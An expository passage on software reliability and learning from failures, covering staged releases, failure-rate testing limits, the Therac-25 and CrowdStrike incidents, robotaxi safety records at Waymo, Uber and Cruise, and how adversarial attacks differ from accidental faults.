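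For the same reason, a small change can break a distant part of the software. Suppose a programmer changes a shop's software to store prices in cents instead of dollars. The checkout still works, but a fraud check that somebody else wrote years ago now treats a $50 order as a $5,000 one and blocks it.

### Releasing a change in stages

Because any change may do unexpected damage, many companies release changes to a few computers first. The security company CrowdStrike caused an outage by skipping this step, and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the usual method. Engineers release the change to a small "canary" group of computers and monitor them for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If all goes well, they repeat the process with larger and larger groups. If something goes wrong, they roll back the change by restoring the previous version.

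The size of the canary group limits what engineers can detect. Suppose a change crashes one computer in 10,000 each day. With 1,000 computers in the group, there is about a 90 percent chance that none crashes on the first day. With 100,000, engineers should see about ten crashes that day. But even a large group won't reveal a fault if the conditions that trigger it don't occur during the trial.

After a serious failure, many software companies write a review of what happened, why their tests missed it and what they will change. They call the review blameless because, like an air crash investigation, it doesn't punish whoever made the mistake. Unlike an airline, a software company usually investigates itself and decides how much to publish.

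### The faults that remain

Engineers call the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults reliability growth. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate it with test data from a command and control system. Both times below are in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total running time in testing | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
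| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testers tend to find those faults first, so each later fault takes longer to appear, and fixing it prevents fewer failures.

Edward Adams of IBM measured how large these differences can be in a 1984 study of the company's software products. In some large systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. (Nobody has to wait that long to see one, because 5,000 customers who each run a program for a year add up to 5,000 years of use.)

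A program might have two faults that each cause a failure once a year, and a thousand that each cause one every 5,000 years. It would fail 2.2 times a year on average. Fixing the two frequent faults would remove 91 percent of the failures. The other thousand together would still cause an average of one failure every five years, and fixing any one of them would reduce that rate by only 0.1 percent.

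A fix can also add a new fault. If each fix has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every ten years, it adds an average of 0.001 failures a year. Fixing one of the rare faults removes only 0.0002 failures a year, so if all failures are equally harmful, the program would be better off without the fix. Adams therefore concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from the relatively few that caused frequent failures. He thought that once a program had been in use for a long time, the typical customer should usually install a fix only after running into the problem. In some large systems, reliability eventually stopped improving because the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

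### Three billion hours

Could engineers instead test a program for so long that they could be confident no serious fault remained? Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. Divide a test of *t* hours into *n* short intervals. The chance of a failure in each interval is about *rt*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches a simple formula:

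chance of no failures = exp(−*rt*)

For 95 percent confidence, engineers need a test that a program failing at rate *r* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting exp(−*rt*) to 0.05 makes *rt* almost exactly 3, so the test must run without a failure for

*t* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

To show that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need to test it for about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a failure. Airliner systems are allowed no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies day and night would still take 34 years. If one copy failed and engineers fixed the fault, the program would have changed and, strictly, they would have to start the test again. The same calculation applies when developers of automated cars count test miles.

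The requirement of one failure per billion hours is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a critical system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways around the limit. One was to extrapolate from how a program's reliability grew as its bugs were fixed. In an experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first bug fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

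Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output most versions agreed on, so that one version's mistake would not matter. As with the MD-11's two lugs, this works well only if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people make similar mistakes on difficult cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions brings some improvement.

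Systems that rarely have to act are an exception, because they can be tested faster than they run in real life. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing can hardly be sped up. But if a program handles one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 16 months by Butler and Finelli's arithmetic. They warned that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that somebody has to check every answer.

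Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking how confident a reasonable person should be in a program after watching it work. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. Even if a team's last ten programs all met the requirement, the next one has only an 11-in-12 chance of meeting it, by the same kind of reasoning.

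They left open the possibility that engineers could build extremely reliable software, but argued that nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) argued more optimistically that reliability predictions can increase trust in critical programs such as the Space Shuttle's flight software. Both views can be right, because evidence can justify more trust in a program without showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

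### What engineers do instead

Aviation regulators don't require a measured failure rate for software, because according to the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote, no available method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. Instead, developers must write down what the software has to do, trace each part of the code to a requirement, review one another's work and test the code thoroughly. This process surely prevents many faults, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

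NASA engineers recommended formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every possible input, including those that would take thousands of years to turn up in testing. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought no practical problem was yet simple enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance. Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct, including the core of an operating system. But a proof can't show that the specification is right. Even if Boeing had proved that MCAS did exactly what its designers specified, MCAS would still have pushed the plane's nose down after a bad sensor reading.

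Engineers can also make safety depend less on the software by keeping critical functions small and separate, and by adding independent devices that can shut the machine down. Britain's nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. By the formula above, about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is feasible. Any further protection has to come from other safeguards.

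### The wrong fix for the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, so a patient could receive an enormous dose if the turntable was in the wrong place. Earlier machines had electrical and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors,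 yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment was about 200. AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, so it changed the design to tolerate a faulty switch. It told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wasn't sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the overdose.

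AECL's claim also made the next accident harder to recognize. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, hospital staff did not believe the improved machine could have caused them, and AECL told them an overdose was impossible.

In March 1986 an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during most of that time. The patient received a huge overdose. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic put the machine back into use, and four days later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce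 the failure. They found that it depended on how fast she typed, so testers who typed slowly would never have seen it.

AECL told hospitals to disable the key used for corrections while it prepared a permanent fix. But in January 1987 a different bug caused another overdose in Yakima. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

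The FDA now concluded that correcting the known bugs was not enough, and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. There was already good evidence that interlocks worked. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug that killed the patients in Tyler, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. At a teaching clinic in Chicago, the bug had merely blown fuses whenever new students made unusual corrections. These were near misses, but nobody traced them to the software until after the deaths in Texas. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

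### When the update is the failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on a computer. Because attackers keep changing their methods, the company often sends it new data about what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that one of these updates, sent at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, was faulty. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reported that television stations went off the air, air travel was disrupted, and hospitals cancelled appointments.

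The fault had been there since February. A new detection feature was defined as having 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. Several later updates worked for the same reason. The 19 July update was the first to require the software to read the 21st input. It read past the end of the list of inputs, and because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

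CrowdStrike had tested the feature when it was new, but it did not release each data update in stages. It withdrew this one after 78 minutes, but that did not help computers that had already crashed and could no longer start normally. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of computers were back online. When an airliner with a hidden defect crashes, investigators can warn airlines that fly the same model. In this case, the update did most of its damage before anyone could learn from the first few computers that crashed.

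CrowdStrike's response was much better than AECL's. Besides correcting the mismatch, it added checks for the same mistake elsewhere, tests of every input, and a limit on what the software could read. It also began releasing these updates in stages, let customers control when they received them, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

Staged release can miss faults, as Google found in June 2025. Its engineers had released new cloud software region by region, but no data that would run the faulty part arrived during the release. Two weeks later, data with some blank fields arrived and ran it. Google's systems copied that data worldwide within seconds, and the software crashed in every region. That November, an oversized data file caused a similar failure across the network of Cloudflare, a company that many websites depend on.

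On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed, with problems reported in 74 countries and territories within about an hour (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). Microsoft traced the outage to a change it had begun releasing in July, which had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then extra traffic from Teams arrived while the company was running a key network gateway with 14 percent less capacity (Slashdot, 2026, *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix*). At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding. Microsoft executives said that each problem might have been easy to resolve by itself (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Microsoft outage*).

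Microsoft's tests had missed the fault because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. The test labs had a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the fault was worse on newer servers with more processing cores. Upgrading the hardware had made the old test results less relevant.

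## How do self-driving fleets learn from rare events?

Self-driving cars meet the same rare dangers as other cars, but their operators can update the software overnight. Waymo runs the best-documented fleet of driverless taxis. Its cars record what their cameras and other sensors detect, so engineers can study strange scenes that ended harmlessly as well as crashes. How safe a fleet can become this way depends partly on how many kinds of strange scene there are.

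### From a yellow coat to an update

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's designers or training data did not cover. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently trained it on data without rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothes.

Suppose a fleet had this fault. Its engineers would correct it roughly like this:

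1. A test car brakes late for a road worker in a yellow coat, and the human safety driver takes over. The car saves its sensor recordings. A collision or a sudden stop can trigger the same step.
2. Engineers search the fleet's other recordings for similar scenes and find 3,000 people in yellow, most of whom were never in danger.
3. Staff label the people in those recordings, which gives the software correct answers to learn from. Where recordings are scarce, engineers simulate the scene and vary the light, the speed and the worker's position.
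4. They retrain the software and test it on yellow coats that were not in the training data. They also rerun thousands of old scenes, in case the software has become worse at detecting cyclists, for example.
5. They send the new version to a few cars, and then to the whole fleet.

Engineers can therefore use one car's mistake to improve the whole fleet within weeks. But retraining is less certain to work than the ladder company's stainless steel pin. Retraining adjusts a huge number of values at once, and engineers usually can't identify which one caused the mistake. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes doesn't fix the behaviour. He suspects this is a particular problem when developers train one system to do everything from interpreting images to steering.

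Simulation can reveal failures before anyone gets hurt. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. That figure depends on how realistic the simulated traffic was, and it applies only to Autoware, not to the software in commercial robotaxis. Koopman cautioned in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that simulations test only what somebody has thought of. *TeraSim* tried to address this by generating varied traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of situations.

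### Why counting takeovers misleads

A disengagement occurs when the self-driving software gives up control during a test or the safety driver takes over. California made companies report their disengagements, and journalists often used the reports to rank the companies.

Ranking companies by their disengagement rates meant little, because the rates depend on where the cars are tested and what the drivers are told. A company that tests in a crowded city centre and has a disengagement every 2,000 miles may well have better software than one that tests on quiet suburban roads and has one every 20,000. A company that tells drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will report more disengagements than one that lets the car try to handle the situation, but its testing is safer.

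Most takeovers prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop, so the total is a poor measure of safety. Each takeover is still useful for finding faults, because engineers can simulate what the car would have done without the driver. When takeovers are very rare, a driver who has had nothing to do for weeks may stop watching the road. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is left in the car to take over.

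### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles would show that such cars were safe. The formula for failure-free testing applies to miles as well as hours. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier, the cars would need

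3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would have to add other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies.

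A fleet learns by changing its software, and strictly speaking, the count of miles driven should restart at zero after each update. In practice, the earlier miles are still good evidence about whatever the update did not change, just as an old 737 part's record still applied if the part's role had not changed. But when software is retrained, it is hard to know what has stayed the same.

Waymo's cars drive enough to reveal common faults quickly. Their driverless total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, so they drove almost 4 million miles a week in those six months. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would appear about four times a week, but one that occurs once in 100 million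 miles would take about six months to appear, and Waymo will usually have changed the software by then.

### The heavy tail

Koopman doubts that companies can deal with rare events by fixing problems as they appear, even with enormous mileage. He argues that the frequencies of these events may have a heavy tail, in which each kind of event hardly ever happens but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of the risk.

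His 2018 talk compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
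| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than before | 1.01 million |

Engineers might have about a thousand surprises to study. If these keep coming from the same hundred problems, the engineers can fix them all. If nearly every surprise is new, a thousand fixes make the car only 1 percent safer. Early in the tests, the two cases would look much the same.

Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Training data can contain plenty of signs, poles and people but no workers holding stop signs.

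Nobody has shown which of Koopman's two worlds is closer to the real one, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for a heavy tail. It reports that unusual behaviour by both human drivers and automated cars follows a power law, under which extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. But this result describes how far drivers stray from normal behaviour, so it doesn't show how many kinds of surprise remain.

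Waymo has issued recalls for several different problems. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because they might hit roadway barriers (NHTSA, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*), and a recall over school buses followed in December. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. A month later Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). A heavy tail of rare events would produce a series like this, but so would the company's expansion onto new roads.

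Waymo replies that its cars now meet difficult situations regularly and could not have such low crash rates if they handled those situations badly. This is a good answer to the claim that edge cases must make robotaxis more dangerous than human drivers, because never driving drunk or distracted can prevent more crashes than edge cases like odd stop signs cause. Koopman's argument is about the stage after the common causes of crashes are gone, when each fix removes less of the remaining risk.

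Software that can't handle every edge case is less of a problem if the car can detect when it needs help and get it. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who view the car's camera feeds and respond to its requests for guidance. This works only if the car requests help when it should, and machine-learning systems are often most overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A widespread emergency could also overwhelm the assistants. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on a citywide traffic-light outage. If 98 percent of cars cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at once.

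### Waymo against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It was done for Waymo itself and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. The table gives crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault. The last column has the 2025 results, as reported by Human Progress.

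| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 93% |
| Side impact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 74% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 82% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

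The advantage was smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Over all crash types, Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 79 to 85 percent, assuming the human rate is exactly right. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95 percent, with a wider interval of about 85 to 99 percent because Waymo had only three such crashes against an expected 58.

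The choice of human baseline is a bigger worry than chance. Waymo bases its baseline on police reports from the areas where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars visit most. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Location matters even more. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 crashes per million miles, but the human baseline is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. This difference in baselines is the main reason the reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix.

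The human baseline also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a tougher comparison, using insurance claims from about 25 million miles of Waymo driving and from recent human-driven models. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the recent models and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars overall. Nobody has a good crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

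The results of an independent study also favour Waymo, though less strongly. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers at the insurer-funded institute read each crash report and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. Its overall crash rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which have to report crashes but not miles.

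This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets, but weaker evidence that they became safe by learning from failures in service. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers had already found 80 percent fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with 82 percent fewer at 271.3 million. Waymo added cities in between, and its totals combine every version of the software, so updates may have helped more than these two figures suggest. But the cars seem to have had most of their safety advantage early in driverless service. The project began in 2009, eleven years before it offered the public driverless rides, and spent much of that time testing with safety drivers and in simulation.

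Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, as the company says. Their total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but a count that ignores fault has to include such crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same mileage, so one or two deaths more or fewer would completely change the result. If Waymo's cars cut the death rate by 80 percent, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it, and at the present pace they would reach that total around the end of 2027.

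### Uber's safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving so that it and Uber's driving software would not interfere with each other.

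The safety driver was supposed to catch such failures, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and blamed Uber for poor supervision and a weak safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Koopman argued that it was no surprise for immature technology to fail, or for a person sitting alone with little to do to stop paying attention. He concluded that a company testing on public roads must make sure its safety drivers stay alert and have time to react.

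Uber stopped its road tests. When it resumed them that December, it put two people in each car, drove more slowly and left the emergency braking on. Uber could have made all of these sensible changes with what it knew before Herzberg died. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

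When Cruise met regulators the next day, many of its employees knew about the dragging. The company played a video of the accident, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen the dragging and learned of it from another agency. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The engineers found a remedy within weeks, but regulators could no longer rely on what Cruise told them. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped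 funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

Regulators depend on robotaxi operators for information about a crash because the operators own the recordings. After an airliner crashes, independent investigators get the flight recorder, so an airline would find it much harder to leave the worst part of the crash out of its account.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has been more open about its failures around school buses than Cruise was about the dragging, but it has had more trouble fixing them. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo found the event through its own monitoring.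 The earliest affected software listed in the report was released on 20 August, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the millions of miles driven before that date could not have revealed it.

A video from Atlanta also showed a Waymo car driving around a bus while children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, and that the company said its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers.

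The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe one from 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Retraining the driving software would not have corrected that answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so being better than human drivers is a low standard here.

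Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, as Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported. Nobody had been hurt in the school-bus incidents, so they were near misses at worst.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total number confidential. The update clearly did not end the problem, but outsiders can't tell whether it reduced the rate of incidents without knowing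 that total and how much the cars drove before and after the fix. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate fell, because the faulty release was in use for only about three months before it and Waymo's cars have driven much more since.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, which St-Pierre (2026) also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. The number of citations also depends on whether violations are recorded. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and Koopman suspects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the same violations have happened unrecorded where buses have no cameras.

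## What changes when failures come from an adversary?

A rare fault in a driving program is hard to find, but its rarity protects passengers until someone finds it. Rarity doesn't protect against an adaptive adversary, an opponent that observes a defence and changes its behaviour to defeat it. A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door tries the windows, whereas wind doesn't change in response to a bridge's new trusses.

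Suppose a bank's payment program skips its password check for one combination of amount and account number, which turns up in one payment in a billion. The bank handles a million payments a day, so its customers trigger the flaw about once every three years. Testing 10 million random payments would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it, and the bank might reasonably ignore a fault that rare. But a thief who got hold of the code and worked out the combination could send 500 payments in an afternoon, and all of them would go through.

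The one-in-a-billion figure was a correct average over ordinary customers' payments, but the thief doesn't choose her payments at random. For the same reason, even three billion hours of failure-free testing would show only that a program handles the kinds of input that came up in the tests, and an attacker looks for other kinds.

### Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is the classic account of how failures caused by an adversary differ from accidental ones. Engineers who want reliable software have to allow for what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors and mistakes (Schneier, 2001, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*). Security engineers have to allow for Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

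Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. These protocols are hard to get right, even though one may have only two to five messages. One published protocol had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, had one that went unnoticed for 17 years.

The 17-year flaw let an attacker who was talking to Alice pass messages between her and Bob until Bob believed that he was talking to Alice. A similar trick lets you do well against a grandmaster at postal chess. You play two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copy each one's moves to the other. Random errors would almost never produce the right protocol messages in the right order. Once somebody had seen the attack, the designers only had to put the names of the parties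 inside the messages to fix the flaw.

Criminals found a similar gap at one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its main computers were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and still use his own PIN. He taught other criminals, and the bank had to start checking every withdrawal online. Attackers therefore have their own learning loop, in which they try something, see what happens and spread what works.

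Defenders can learn from past attacks too. Anderson and Needham drew rules of thumb from the failures they knew, such as naming the parties in every message where identity matters. They also recommended mathematical methods for checking protocols, which had already exposed many flaws. But neither approach caught everything. They wrote that designers can check for the old mistakes, but that it is hard to simulate how a malicious adversary will behave.

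### Is patching worth the trouble?

An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find nearly all of them. A program might have 10,000 security flaws, all equally hard to find. If defenders find and fix 1,000 of them in a year and a lone attacker finds one, there is a 90 percent chance that the defenders missed the attacker's flaw.

This arithmetic led some people to ask whether finding and patching flaws does any good. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that publishing a flaw along with its patch also tells attackers about it, and that many users take months to install the patch. If the person who found the flaw had kept quiet, perhaps no attacker would ever have discovered it. By his reasoning, publishing reduces the harm only if

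*p* × (secret attacks + public attacks) > public attacks

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, and the other terms are the cost of attacks before and after it becomes public. If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, *p* must be above 80 percent.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla checked whether people found fewer flaws in a given version of software as it aged, which would suggest that its flaws were running out. Using records from an American government database, he examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106, and found no clear decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even on the interpretation most favourable to patching, it took about two and a half years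 to find half of the flaws.

Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks. His data were poor, and he did not claim to have shown that searching for flaws was useless.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered him with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. Its complete history of changes is public, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. They covered 15 versions and 140 flaws over seven and a half years, starting in May 1998. Of those flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. That number is less surprising given that at least 61 percent of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

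Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A reliability-growth model, of the kind engineers use for ordinary software faults, suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. If so, roughly 40 remained after seven and a half years of work by an unusually careful team.

Reports may also have fallen from 58 to 28 because skilled people spent less time searching the code. That time is the natural unit of exposure here, but nobody records it. If they had searched half as much in the later years, reports would have fallen about as far without any improvement in the code. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged this possibility.

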